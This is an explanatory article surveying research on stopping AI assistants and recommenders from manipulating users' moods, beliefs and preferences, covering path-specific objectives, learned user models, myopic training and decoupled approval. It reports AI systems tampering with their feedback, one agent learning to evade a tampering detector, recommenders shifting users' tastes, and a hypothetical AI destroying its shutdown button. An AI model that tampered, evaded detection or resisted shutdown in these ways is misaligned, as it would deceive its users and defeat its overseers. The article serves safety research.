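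An ordinary agent barges and then takes the short path, for a total reward of 10. The researchers treated the person's position as delicate and used the fixed-state baseline, so the training objective scored every action as if the person were still on the path. Barging then gains nothing, so the agent takes the long path for a reward of 1.

Farquhar and colleagues also scored both agents with a penalty of 11 for barging, to represent what the designer really cares about. By that measure the ordinary agent gets −1 and the path-specific agent gets 1. They admit that the designer could have used the penalty from the start in a problem this simple, but the example matters for cases where nobody can write the penalty down.

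In another version, the agent had a 10% chance of acting at random at each step, so it sometimes pushed the person into the river by accident. It then took the short path. Its average reward rose to 1.43, and its average with the penalty was 0.9. The agent responds to changes in the delicate state without causing them on purpose. Some people will find its behaviour after the accident callous, and nothing in the objective would make it help the person out of the water.

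### The simulated recommender

The second experiment is closer to a commercial system. Farquhar and colleagues took a simulation by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike in which small neural networks recommend 10 types of article to 10 types of user. A table gives the probability that each type of user clicks on each type of article, and the recommender receives a reward of 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. Users who click become more loyal and visit more often. All users become slightly more interested in whatever they see. Training lasted 2,000 steps, and every 10 steps copies of the best-scoring networks replaced the worst.

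That replacement step rewards networks for what their earlier recommendations did to the audience. A network scores well if predictable users visit more often and if their tastes become more predictable still. Farquhar and colleagues treated preferences as delicate and loyalty as robust, on the assumption that a recommender may fairly win loyalty with good service but should not try to reshape people's tastes. They then changed the score that decided which networks survived:

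| Baseline | Preferences used in the score |
|---|---|
| Fixed state | Users' original preferences |
| State baseline | Preferences in which each user's favourite type of article gains a little at every step |
| Policy baseline | Preferences that users would have developed if they had received random recommendations |

Over 100 runs, all three versions slowed the drift in preferences compared with ordinary training, and the policy baseline did slightly better than the others. Accuracy did not drop meaningfully. Loyalty changed at about the same rate as before, as the designers intended, and the extra computation added less than 15% to training time.

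Preferences still drifted under every method. Even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some drift, because people in the simulation come to like what they see. An accurate recommender causes more, since it keeps showing people the topics they already prefer. Krueger and colleagues' own remedy was to move the networks between groups of users at every step, so that a network would seldom benefit from the changes it had caused. This slowed learning, and preferences drifted less at first. Later the networks became more accurate than they would have been without it, and the drift increased.

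The result supports the claim that the objective weakens the effect of a bad incentive. It is weaker evidence about real users, because the researchers wrote the rules for how preferences changed and could therefore compute the baselines exactly. Computing the baselines would be the hardest part with real people.

### Not trying to influence

The drift in the simulation shows why stability matters. A system with a path-specific objective doesn't try to influence the delicate state, but it doesn't try to avoid influencing it either. An *impact penalty* is meant to make the system avoid that influence by reducing the reward whenever the delicate state moves away from a baseline.

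Two more replies to the landlord question show the difference. *Polished help* is slightly more useful than plain help ($E = 2.1$), but so fluent that the user ends up thinking the assistant is hardly ever wrong ($B = 5$). *Chilly help* is as useful as plain help ($E = 2$) but includes a curt remark that cancels the lift in mood ($m = -1$). The last column subtracts one point for each point that mood or belief differs from its baseline of zero.

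| Action | $E$ | $M$ | $B$ | Total effect | Path-specific effect | Total effect with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Flattery | 0.5 | 4.25 | 4 | 5.9 | 0.5 | −2.35 |
| Polished help | 2.1 | 1.05 | 5 | 5.44 | 2.1 | −0.61 |
| Chilly help | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The path-specific objective neither rewards nor penalizes the inflated trust, so it favors polished help, which is more useful by 0.1. This is fine if a user's opinion of an assistant is stable, but if it isn't, the assistant has done harm without any incentive to do so.

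With the penalty, the assistant earns the most reward by helping coldly, because this spoils the pleasure of being helped and so keeps the user's mood where it was. In the graph, the penalty adds an arrow from mood to reward, and the path from the action through mood to the reward creates a control incentive. A recommender penalised for changes in its users' tastes would have a similar reason to discourage interests they might have developed through its suggestions.

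*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) formalises this notion of "trying". It defines an agent as intending an outcome if some other action would become just as good for the agent once it was guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If Bob were sure to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intends to get the money. If Alice's car were sure to burn anyway, he would still start the fire, so he doesn't intend to destroy it. The graphical test for intention is the same as the test for a control incentive.

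By this standard, the assistant that chose polished help did not intend to inflate the user's trust. Ward and colleagues note that their definition matches what lawyers call direct intent, and that a broader notion, indirect intent, also includes side effects that were almost certain.

Whether beliefs and moods are stable is an empirical question. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think critically and encounter many competing influences. But they also describe how this could fail: the articles someone finds most interesting, given what they already believe, might be the ones that would radicalise them. A single example can show that a state is unstable, but proving stability is much harder. The argument from competing influences also seems weaker for a user's opinion of an assistant they talk to alone, because there may be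 few other influences to counter the assistant's.

### Earlier proposals as special cases

Under several earlier proposals, a system would ignore some of its own influence. Farquhar and colleagues show that many of these proposals amount to path-specific objectives, each with a particular delicate state and baseline.

The most direct ancestor is a forum post by the researcher Jessica Taylor, who credits the idea to Chris Olah. Taylor (2016), in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, imagines an AI with a shutdown button and four possible actions. The AI's utility depends on its action and on whether the button ends up pressed:

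| Action | What happens to the button | Utility if not pressed | Utility if pressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | Not pressed | 0 | 10 |
| Press the button, then shut down | Pressed | 0 | 5 |
| Make 10 paperclips | Pressed | 10 | 0 |
| Destroy the button, make 9 paperclips | Not pressed | 9 | 0 |

An ordinary maximiser would destroy the button and collect 9 paperclips. Taylor's AI treats the state of the button as something its action can't change. Destroying the button is then never better, since making 10 paperclips is at least as good whether or not the button is pressed.

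The AI in this version works out the probability of a press from its own behaviour, which makes its reasoning circular. If it makes paperclips, the button gets pressed, in which case it would have done better to shut down. If it shuts down, nobody presses the button, and it would have done better to make paperclips. The only solution is to randomise between the two actions, and with these utilities each must have a probability of one half, so that both are worth 5. Farquhar and colleagues avoid the circularity by requiring a baseline that doesn't depend on the policy being trained. With "not pressed" as the baseline, the AI makes 10 paperclips, and humans then switch it off.

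A commenter on Taylor's post went further and asked for an AI that reacts to signs of a coming shutdown without trying to influence the button. The agent in the river example behaves roughly this way, because it adjusts when the person has fallen in but never pushes them on purpose.

Another special case is the *frozen preference model*. Everitt and colleagues proposed rewarding a recommender for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences, instead of the clicks it gets. Changing the user's opinions then doesn't raise the reward, but recommending things the user already likes still does. This is a fixed-state baseline with preferences as the delicate state. It works only if the model accurately predicts how the original user would respond. A model trained on clicks from a long session would include the effect of earlier posts on the user, so Everitt and colleagues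 suggest training it to predict clicks on each post when offered individually.

*Counterfactual rewards* apply the idea to *reward tampering*, in which a system interferes with the process that computes its reward. The delicate state is the reward function. The designer evaluates the system with the reward function that would have existed under a different policy, so the baseline is a policy baseline. Decoupled approval, which scores an action other than the one the system carries out, fits the same scheme.

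Each of these proposals is safe only if the part of the world it protects is stable. Farquhar and colleagues point out that earlier work had not acknowledged this assumption. The code of a reward function may well be stable, since ordinary activity seldom rewrites it by accident, but a person's tastes are much less certain to be.

### What the designer still has to supply

Farquhar and colleagues concede four difficulties besides stability, one of which is finding the graph. Everitt and colleagues observe that the causal links often follow from how a designer builds the system and its objective. This is true of a reward function but not of a user's mood. Carroll and colleagues add that the boundary between a person's beliefs and preferences is unclear, although the diagram needs a separate variable for each. Cutting the arrows into $M$ and $B$ would also leave open the route through how the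 user interprets the rating scale.

Estimating the effects is also difficult, though a designer can compute them in a simulation. Farquhar and colleagues note that even with poor estimates, the model has no path from the action to the delicate state, so it contains no incentive to influence that state. Poor estimates may still lead the system to earn reward for the wrong things.

The designer must also observe the delicate state, at least in part. A fixed-state baseline for mood requires knowing the user's mood when the conversation starts. The obvious way to find out is to ask the user, but the answer is another report with the same problems as the star rating.

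Finally, someone has to decide what counts as delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues describe as a complicated ethical decision. That decision determines which kinds of influence can earn reward. They let their own recommender earn reward by building loyalty, while the working example treats a fairly similar variable, the user's high opinion of the assistant, as off limits.

### What later work has made of it

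*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) tested the method on two small games. In one, a player who is strong nine times out of ten chooses whether to defend or retreat, and an opponent who sees only that choice decides whether to attack. Without a safeguard, the player learns to always defend, which deceives the opponent whenever the player is weak. After the researchers removed the arrow from the player's choice to the opponent's, the player learned to be honest.

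In the other game, one player knows a hidden number and sends a signal to a second player, who bets on the number. The first player normally gains when the bet is right, but one time in ten it can gain more from a particular wrong bet. It can earn only by influencing the second player, so when that route is cut, every policy is worth the same and the first player learns nothing. A rival method, which checks each new policy for deception and rejects the deceptive ones, found the best honest policy in both games. However, it tests every possible situation, which may be impractical in anything larger, and it needs a safe policy to start from.

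Sahbane and colleagues conclude that cutting a path to another agent's decisions also rules out teaching, persuading and coordinating with that agent. This is a serious drawback for an assistant, because much good advice works by changing what people believe. The user with the landlord problem, for example, benefits from learning what the law says about deposits. A designer would have to model beliefs about the law and beliefs about the assistant as separate variables, then keep the route through beliefs about the law open and cut the route through beliefs about the assistant.

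Related calculations work well when the unwanted route runs through something easy to record. *Counterfactual Learning on Graphs* (2023), a survey, describes a recommender that deals with clickbait. An item's headline and other displayed features can attract a click directly, or through what they contribute to the item as a whole. The recommender subtracts the direct effect from the total and ranks items by what is left.

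Shrivastava, Kawakami and colleagues (2026), in *Fixed-Confidence Best-Arm Identification for Causal Mediation Analysis*, developed an efficient way to find the best option when one route doesn't count. They tested it on about 3.16 million views of online adverts, from which they selected ten adverts. Some had more clicks partly because they had appeared in better positions on the page. To remove that advantage, the method scores each advert $x$ as

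$$\theta(x) = \sum_z P_x(\text{click} \mid z)\, P_{x_0}(z)$$

where $z$ is the type of position and $x_0$ is a baseline advert. The score is the click rate that $x$ would have if it appeared in the same mix of positions as $x_0$. The advert with the highest ordinary click rate had been in the top position 23.7% of the time. The winner under the new score had been there only 9.9% of the time. In 100 runs the method always found the right advert, after a median of 12,928 views, while sampling all ten equally took 21,248.

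This is the same calculation that gave help 2.0 and flattery 0.5, applied to real data. But it involves a single decision, uses a position the website records, and assumes that nothing unmeasured affects both the position and the click. Shrivastava and colleagues leave path-specific objectives in more general graphs to future work.

Research on language models has so far used the analysis of incentives more than the objective itself. In *MONA*, Farquhar and colleagues use the control-incentive test to prove that their training method gives a language model no incentive to influence later states and rewards. The method needs no graph of the user's mind. They also count the frozen preference model as a special case of *MONA*, so that proposal now belongs to two families.

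None of this work trains an assistant on real users' ratings while holding their moods or beliefs at a baseline. To do that, a designer would need a model of how those states change. In 2022, Farquhar and colleagues thought the most promising progress towards such a model came from attempts to learn it from users' behaviour.

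## Second view: the model is learned from users' behaviour

A graph drawn by hand is likely to be wrong somewhere, because so many things can affect a star rating and people differ so much. But companies keep records of what very large numbers of people did after a system showed them something. On the second view, the user model should learn from these records how people change, and the designer should assume as little as possible.

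Carroll and colleagues set out this view for recommender systems in 2022. Until then, researchers had estimated recommenders' effects on people by analysing old records, by simulating users with hand-written rules, or by experimenting on real users. Old records cover only recommenders that have already run, hand-written rules may be wrong, and an experiment exposes people to a recommender before anyone knows how it will affect them. Carroll and colleagues proposed learning the rules of users' behaviour from the records, then using them to forecast a new recommender's effects before its release. They also doubted that removing a system's incentive to influence people would be enough, because even recommenders that optimise only for the next click can shift users in systematic and unwelcome ways.

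### From choices to hidden preferences

At each step $t$ the recommender shows the user a *slate*, which is a list of items $s_t$, and the user picks one item, $x_t$. The method describes items and preferences as lists of numbers. A user with preferences $u$ gets this much value from the chosen item:

$$\hat r_t(u) = u^\top x_t$$

A user's current preferences, $u_t$, are one part of a hidden state that also includes whatever else affects their later behaviour, such as what they expect the recommender to show them next. An item's value is high when it matches these preferences. Each slate can change the hidden state, and the designer doesn't have to specify how.

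The designer does have to specify how preferences lead to choices. Carroll and colleagues assume that

$$P(x_t = x \mid s_t, u_t) \propto P(s_t = x)\, e^{\beta x^\top u_t}$$

where $P(s_t = x)$ is how common the item is in the slate and $\beta$ is how reliably the user picks what they prefer. If two items are equally common and are worth 1 and 0 to the user, the user picks the better one 73% of the time when $\beta = 1$ and 98% of the time when $\beta = 4$.

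This rule lets a network learn about preferences that nobody recorded. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, reads a user's past slates and choices and outputs probabilities for their next preferences. The choice rule turns these into probabilities for the next choice:

$$P(x_{t+1} \mid s_{t+1}, \text{history}) = \sum_{u} P(x_{t+1} \mid u, s_{t+1})\, P(u \mid \text{history})$$

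Training adjusts the network so that this prediction better matches what the user picked. The network never receives the user's true preferences, so it infers the preferences that would best explain the choices if the rule is correct.

To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the designer then repeats four steps:

1. Feed in a user's history and get probabilities for their next preferences.
2. Draw a slate from the new recommender.
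3. Draw a choice using the predicted preferences and the choice rule.
4. Add the slate and the choice to the history as if they had really happened.

Many runs give a range of possible futures for each user. The new recommender may produce histories unlike any in the records, so the forecast is more likely to be accurate if the records come from many different recommenders.

### Penalising departures from safe shifts

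A designer who can forecast that people's tastes will change still needs a way to judge whether the change is bad. Carroll and colleagues list a few "safe shifts" that they trust and measure how far a recommender departs from them, which avoids having to define bad changes. In one safe shift, preferences stay at their initial value $u_0$. In another, they develop as they would if the recommender showed items at random, $u_t^{\text{rnd}}$, which is meant to approximate having no recommender. These two shifts closely resemble the fixed-state and policy baselines that Farquhar and colleagues use.

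The measure of departure is

$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[\hat r_t(u_t) - \hat r_t(u_t^{\text{safe}})\right]$$

Both terms measure the value of the items the user chose with the new recommender, one by the preferences the user ended up with and the other by the preferences they would have had under the safe shift. The difference is large if someone has come to love things they would otherwise have found worthless.

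The training objective adds the value of the chosen items under each safe shift to ordinary engagement:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\hat r_t(u_t) + \nu_1 \hat r_t(u_0) + \nu_2 \hat r_t(u_t^{\text{rnd}})\right]$$

The experiments gave all three terms equal weight.

Unlike a path-specific objective, this one keeps the incentive to change people, because the engagement term rewards making users easier to satisfy and the other terms only counteract it. Those other terms also depend on items that users pick with their changed preferences, so the recommender can raise its reward by holding preferences still. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that a system trained only to stay near users' initial preferences would act to keep people as they were, much as an impact penalty favoured the chilly assistant. The penalty also discourages harmless changes that are missing from the list.

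### Results with simulated users

Researchers can't observe real users' true preferences, so Carroll and colleagues tested the network's inferences on simulated users. Each user's preferences were a direction on a circle, starting near 130°. The users gradually adopted preferences that they expected to be easier to satisfy, a rule adapted from an economic theory of how people choose their own tastes. The researchers deliberately gave the recommender a reason to manipulate users by making the reliability $\beta$ peak at 1 near 80° and at 4 near 270°. The recommender could gain engagement by moving users towards those points, where their choices became more predictable.

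The transformer was trained on 7,500 of 10,000 generated histories, each ten steps long. On the rest, it inferred preferences almost as well as a method that was given the true rules for how preferences change, and its accuracy fell only slightly when the assumed rule for how users choose was somewhat wrong. It also forecast how preferences would drift under a random recommender, although its training data included no histories from one.

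Carroll and colleagues then trained recommenders using the true rules of change, so that errors in the learned model couldn't affect the comparison. "Short-term" recommenders maximised the score of the next step, and "long-term" ones maximised the total score over time. The combined score is the sum of the other three columns, apart from rounding.

| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial preferences | Value by preferences under random slates | Combined |
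|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-term, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-term recommender drove users' preferences into one small region. It had the highest engagement, but what users chose had slightly negative value when judged by their original preferences. The penalty reduced engagement by about 30% and raised the combined score from 6.33 to 16.05. The higher score is partly to be expected, because only the penalised recommender was trained on the combined score. The results show more clearly that a system can avoid most of the shift and keep most of the engagement.

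A real company wouldn't know the true rules, so it would have to use the learned model both to train the recommender and to estimate its score. The next table compares the learned model's estimates with the true combined scores of four long-term recommenders.

| Recommender | Trained on | True score | Estimated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | True rules | 6.33 | 8.91 |
| No penalty | Learned model | 3.36 | 7.17 |
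| With penalty | True rules | 16.05 | 14.87 |
| With penalty | Learned model | 15.52 | 15.15 |

Both penalised recommenders still ranked well above both unpenalised ones, although the two penalised ones swapped places. The estimates were much too high for the recommenders that manipulated. For the one trained on the true rules, the learned model estimated the value by preferences under random slates at 2.05, when the true value was −1.09. A company using these estimates to pick the better of two very different recommenders would have chosen correctly, but one that released anything scoring above 8 would have released a manipulative recommender. The overestimate was largest for the recommender trained inside the learned model, which is relevant to how training exploits a model's errors.

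These results all came from users whose choices followed a rule close to the one the method assumed. Carroll and colleagues expect real people's preferences to depend on many other beliefs about the world, and think learning these effects could take much more data, and more varied data.

### Predicting engagement, satisfaction and belief

A designer can drop the choice rule and predict behaviour alone, but the model then no longer represents preferences. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this with real data in *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation*. They started with 636 million events from a Chinese short-video platform and kept 435,000 samples, each with 150 steps of one person's history. A language model trained on these samples predicts whether a person will like, share, favourite or dislike a new video, and what comment they might leave.

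This user model then provides the reward for training a separate recommender. The recommender proposes several items for the same history, and the reward for each is the rating, from 1 to 5, that the user model predicts. Records alone can't be used to compare these items, because they contain a response only to the item that the platform showed. Li and colleagues tested the method on English-language reviews of products and local businesses. A recommender with 1.7 billion parameters matched or beat much larger language models at picking out the item a user preferred.

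Learned user models can therefore already be used to train other systems. But this model has no variables for preference, mood or belief, so the recommender's reward is the total predicted effect, through every route. If people rate videos higher when the videos flatter them, the recommender will learn to pick those videos.

In *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) tried to infer from people's behaviour how satisfied they were with the AI-written summaries that appear above search results. The same behaviour can have opposite meanings. Someone who spends a long time on a web page below the summary may be dissatisfied because the summary didn't answer their question, or satisfied because it made them curious about something related. Their system, STaRS, uses a language model to interpret each action in context, label it as a good, bad or neutral sign,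 and then predict a rating out of five.

On 1,318 searches from a commercial search engine, the predictions correlated at 0.46 with users' own ratings and were wrong by 1.08 points on average. The best method that did not use behaviour data correlated at 0.37. Users had also ticked reasons for their ratings, such as "Too Verbose" or "Trustworthy". The system's interpretations included at least one of a user's reasons in 50.23% of cases, although its training had not used those reasons. The average overlap between the two sets of reasons was only 19%.

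In one case, a user searched for conference poster layouts, looked at the summary for 42.6 seconds, and then searched for a two-column poster and a colour scheme. STaRS inferred from the long look that the summary was wordy, and from the new search that the user had taken the summary's advice. The user had indeed ticked "Too Verbose". A version trained without feedback on its interpretations of single actions inferred instead that the summary was comprehensive but had missed what the user wanted.

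Wang and colleagues suggest using the predicted satisfaction as a reward for improving the summaries, which would again reward the total effect. Crediting only a summary's usefulness would require knowing the reasons behind each rating, and the system recovers none of them in about half of cases. The reasons users tick are also self-reports. Someone in a good mood after a compliment might tick "Relevant" without realising that the compliment had influenced them.

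In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can predict what a person will believe after talking to an AI assistant. They had 1,035 people talk to an assistant about everyday questions, such as whether to start investing. Each person rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Four language models then predicted the final rating from the initial rating and the conversation.

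The correlation between predicted and actual shifts was between 0.38 and 0.46. The root-mean-square error was 20 to 22 points. Since the actual shifts had a standard deviation of about 22 points, guessing the average shift for everyone would have done nearly as well by that measure. On average, GPT-4o's predictions were 1.3 points too low and Llama's were 2.8 points too high. Giving the models each person's demographic details and personality scores made little difference.

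These models take the finished conversation as input, including everything the person typed. Computing a path-specific reward would be harder, because a user model would also have to predict what the person would have believed after a baseline reply that the assistant never sent.

### The AI's own model of its users

A more ambitious version of this view needs no separate user model. An AI system that can reliably influence people may already have learned how they work. If so, developers could try to extract and use that knowledge. Richens and Everitt (2024) give a theoretical reason to expect such knowledge. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, they prove that any system able to adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of it.

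The changes in the theorem are interventions on the environment's variables, and the system is told which one is in force. The system's expected reward under each intervention must be within $\delta$ of the best achievable. One can then work out an approximate causal model from the system's decisions alone. For small $\delta$, the model's error grows in proportion to $\delta$. If $\delta = 0$, the model is exact, except in rare cases where the numbers cancel out.

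The proof looks for the points at which the system switches from one action to another. Suppose an assistant can send the user with the landlord problem either a long explanation or a template letter. The explanation earns 1 if the user is patient and 0 otherwise, while the letter always earns 0.6. An experimenter wants to find $p$, the chance that being upset leaves this user patient enough for the explanation. The experimenter tells the assistant that the user will be made patient with probability $\alpha$ and will otherwise be made upset. The expected reward for the explanation is then

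$$\alpha + (1 - \alpha)p$$

The best policy is to switch from the letter to the explanation when this reaches 0.6. If the assistant switches at $\alpha = 0.2$, then $0.2 + 0.8p = 0.6$, so $p = 0.5$. The experimenter has learned how mood affects patience by watching which document the assistant would send.

Richens and Everitt present the theorem as a reply to people who think safety methods based on causal models are impractical because the models are hard to learn. They argue that a sufficiently capable system must already have learned a causal model that could support those methods.

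Applying this to users' minds is difficult. The original theorem covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, which excludes an assistant that changes its user's mood. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, removed that restriction and showed how to apply the result when the system sees only part of its environment. Their result still requires the system to cope with a wide range of interventions, and an assistant could be very good with ordinary users without being that robust. Richens and Everitt also note that no system can learn a causal model from training data that are compatible with several.

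Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a related result for systems that can achieve many goals, each made up of up to $n$ steps. The system's policy determines the probability $P$ of moving from one state to another after an action, with an error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

where $\delta$ is now the system's failure rate relative to the best possible policy. For a system that never does worse than the best policy on goals of 51 steps, a probability of 0.5 can be recovered to within 0.1. This theorem assumes that the system observes the whole state, and no assistant observes the whole of a user's mind. The recovered probabilities also describe how the state as a whole changes. They don't reveal whether, within a single step, mood improved because of the help or because of a compliment. For systems that are optimal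 only at immediate goals, Richens and colleagues proved that the policy reveals nothing useful about these probabilities.

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, points out that the causal-model theorem does not show how, or whether, the system represents the model internally. Extracting the model also requires knowing the system's goal, because the same behaviour can fit many combinations of goal and model. Developers may not know whether an assistant trained on ratings is pursuing high ratings, helpfulness or something else.

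Developers could instead ask the AI how it expects a user to feel. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, studied whether training can make a system answer such questions honestly when developers can't observe the answer. They considered training that depends only on the system's behaviour and doesn't favour one highly capable system over another. Even if the feedback is always correct, such training may produce a system that gives the answers its evaluator would accept instead of its own best guess. If the evaluator makes mistakes in a pattern the system can learn, every sufficiently capable system will answer this way.

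Such mistakes seem likely with mood, because the evaluator would have to rely on what users say about it. The AI would then learn to predict those answers instead of the mood. The result does not rule out training that also uses evidence from inside the system, and Friedl and colleagues suggest getting feedback from interpretability methods, which examine a system's internal workings.

### What the records leave out

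However a designer obtains the model, records of behaviour can fit several accounts of the user's mind equally well. Suppose the records from the working example contain only actions and ratings, 2.8 for help and 5.9 for flattery. The original equations fit these records perfectly. So does a model in which the rating simply equals the benefit, with a benefit of 2.8 from help and 5.9 from flattery. More records of the same two actions would never distinguish the models, but they give opposite rewards:

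| User model | Predicted ratings (help, flattery) | Reward for help | Reward for flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original equations | 2.8, 5.9 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Rating equals benefit | 2.8, 5.9 | 2.8 | 5.9 |

An assumed link between hidden states and behaviour lets a designer choose between such models. In Carroll and colleagues' method, the choice rule provides this link for preferences. They found that a less accurate rule also predicted users' choices less well, so a designer can detect some wrong assumptions by checking predictions. That check would not help here, because both models predict every rating correctly. To tell them apart, the designer would have to collect separate evidence about mood and belief, or assume how they affect ratings.

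### The same model can plan manipulation

A good user model is also useful to a system that manipulates people. Richens and Everitt proved that a causal model is enough to find good policies for any reward defined on its variables, without more data. A user model that can estimate how many points a compliment added to a user's reported wellbeing can also be used to find the compliment that would add the most.

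In Carroll and colleagues' experiments, for example, the unpenalised recommender trained inside the learned model had no contact with the simulated users it would later serve, yet it had the lowest true score of all. The learned model was accurate enough for training to produce a harmful recommender, though too inaccurate to measure the harm.

A developer could keep the user model separate from the system in training and pass on only the reward, as Li and colleagues do. The system then can't consult the model directly, but it still learns from the reward which actions work on people, and if the reward is badly designed, it would learn to manipulate them. Refusing to build a user model may not prevent this either. If the theorems about world models apply to assistants, an assistant that can help many kinds of people in many situations will have learned how people respond, whether or not its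 developers built a user model.

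## Third view: design the reward so that no model of the mind is needed

The first two views require a roughly accurate model of the user's mind. Such a model may be impossible to build, because people differ in how they arrive at their ratings and very different models can fit the same records. On the third view, rather than model the mind, the designer should change what people give feedback on, or when they give it, so that the AI gains nothing by influencing them.

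In *MONA*, Farquhar and colleagues make a related argument about *reward hacking*, which means earning a high reward in a way the designer would not want. Developers usually change the reward to discourage a hack after they notice it, but this stops working once training finds hacks that nobody notices. Farquhar and colleagues therefore look for rewards under which a hack earns nothing even if no one can recognise it.

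### Short horizons

The *optimisation horizon* is the number of steps over which training adds up the reward for an action. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action at step $t$ with

$$r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. *Myopic* training uses a horizon of one step, so only $r_t$ counts.

A short horizon closes routes that run through the user's later states. Suppose the assistant could persuade the user with the landlord problem that all other sources of advice are unreliable. This makes the present conversation less useful and costs 2 points, but every later conversation earns 0.5 points more. Ignoring the discount, the net gain over $h$ conversations is

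$$0.5(h - 1) - 2$$

which is positive only if $h$ is more than 5. With a shorter horizon, training gives the assistant no reason to do this.

Carroll and colleagues (2024) proved a general result of this kind for a user who can change once and never change back. If the best long-run average reward is higher after the change than before it, causing the change is always optimal when the horizon is long enough. A short horizon also prevents a system from learning any influence that takes more steps than the horizon.

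But a short horizon can also leave out harms that influence causes later. A misleading headline gets a click immediately, but the reader may trust the site less afterwards. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a recommender that counts only the next click always chooses clickbait, while one with a longer horizon avoids it. They note that this was among YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. Flattery in the working example is similar, since it earns its 5.9 points within a single reply.

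The designer also has to know how quickly influence takes hold and how long it lasts. In the example above, a horizon of five conversations is safe only because the persuasion loses 2 points and then gains back 0.5 at a time. If it lost only 1 point, it would produce a net gain after three conversations. The designer can avoid writing down a user model, but still needs facts about users' minds to choose the horizon.

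It can even be hard to tell what a system's horizon is. Farquhar and colleagues' simulated recommender learned from single clicks, but regularly replacing weaker networks in effect lengthened its horizon. A company could lengthen an assistant's horizon in the same way if it trains the assistant on single replies but keeps whichever version has the best ratings after a month.

### Feedback on an action the system did not take

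*Approval* is a supervisor's judgement of how good an action is, including its later consequences. Because the judgement already covers the future, training can use a one-step horizon and still produce behaviour that plans ahead. But an action might distort the supervisor's judgement of it. A person could avoid this by scoring every proposed action before the system carries it out, but Uesato and colleagues consider this impractical.

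Their alternative, decoupled approval, draws two actions independently from the system's policy. The system carries out one, and the supervisor gives feedback on the other, called the *query*. Training changes only how likely the system is to choose the query.

Suppose a user's undistorted approval is 2 for help and 0.5 for flattery, and receiving flattery adds 4 to whatever score the user gives next. If the user scores the reply they received, help gets 2 and flattery gets 4.5. Now suppose the user scores a separate query, and the assistant flatters half the time. The average scores are

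$$\text{help: } 2 + 0.5 \times 4 = 4$$

$$\text{flattery: } 0.5 + 0.5 \times 4 = 2.5$$

Flattery inflates both scores equally, so help still scores 1.5 higher. Uesato and colleagues proved that if the distortion adds the same amount for every query, the average training update is the same as with undistorted feedback.

The researchers tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks stores the agent's feedback, so the agent can change its feedback by moving a block. They counted an episode as tampering if the stored feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10. They used two standard training algorithms, Q-learning and policy gradients.

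| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
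| Feedback the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The detector result supports the case against relying on a model of bad influence. The detector, a neural network, caught every episode of tampering by an agent that had not trained against it, but an agent that had trained against it learned to evade it by shifting both blocks a little at a time.

Approval with a one-step horizon accounts for most of the reduction in tampering. Agents trained this way did not seek out the blocks, but they tampered when they came across them. Decoupling removed much of the remaining tampering. But the supervisor was unrealistically good, because its approval came from a network trained on the true rewards.

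Uesato and colleagues concede that their assumption about distortion is too strong for many real settings. It fails for "self-aggrandizing actions", which raise the feedback only for queries about themselves. Suppose flattery adds 4 to the user's scores, but only for flattering replies. If the assistant flatters with probability $p$, help gets 2 on average and flattery gets $0.5 + 4p$, so flattery scores higher when $p$ exceeds 0.375. The assistant would therefore learn to stop flattering if it started below that rate, and to flatter more if it started above it. Uesato and colleagues suspect that their guarantee could still hold when such actions are rare enough, but they leave the proof to future work.

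This fits Farquhar and colleagues' paper on path-specific objectives, which classifies the method as a policy baseline in which the baseline action is another sample from the system's own policy. The user therefore judges each query in whatever state of mind the assistant's usual behaviour has produced.

Conversation raises a further difficulty. A supervisor can judge the idea of moving a block without anyone moving it, but a user has to read a reply to rate it, and reading it exposes them to any flattery it contains. Someone else could rate the query instead, but they would have to imagine how the user would have taken a reply the user never received, so the reward would again depend on a model of the user, this time the rater's.

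### Approval before the consequences

*MONA* stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. The system learns to maximise the reward for its next step alone:

$$r_{\text{MONA}} = r^I + r^A$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be later. The forecast must not use what happens after the step. A system trained this way can learn a long plan only if each step looks sensible to the overseer in advance.

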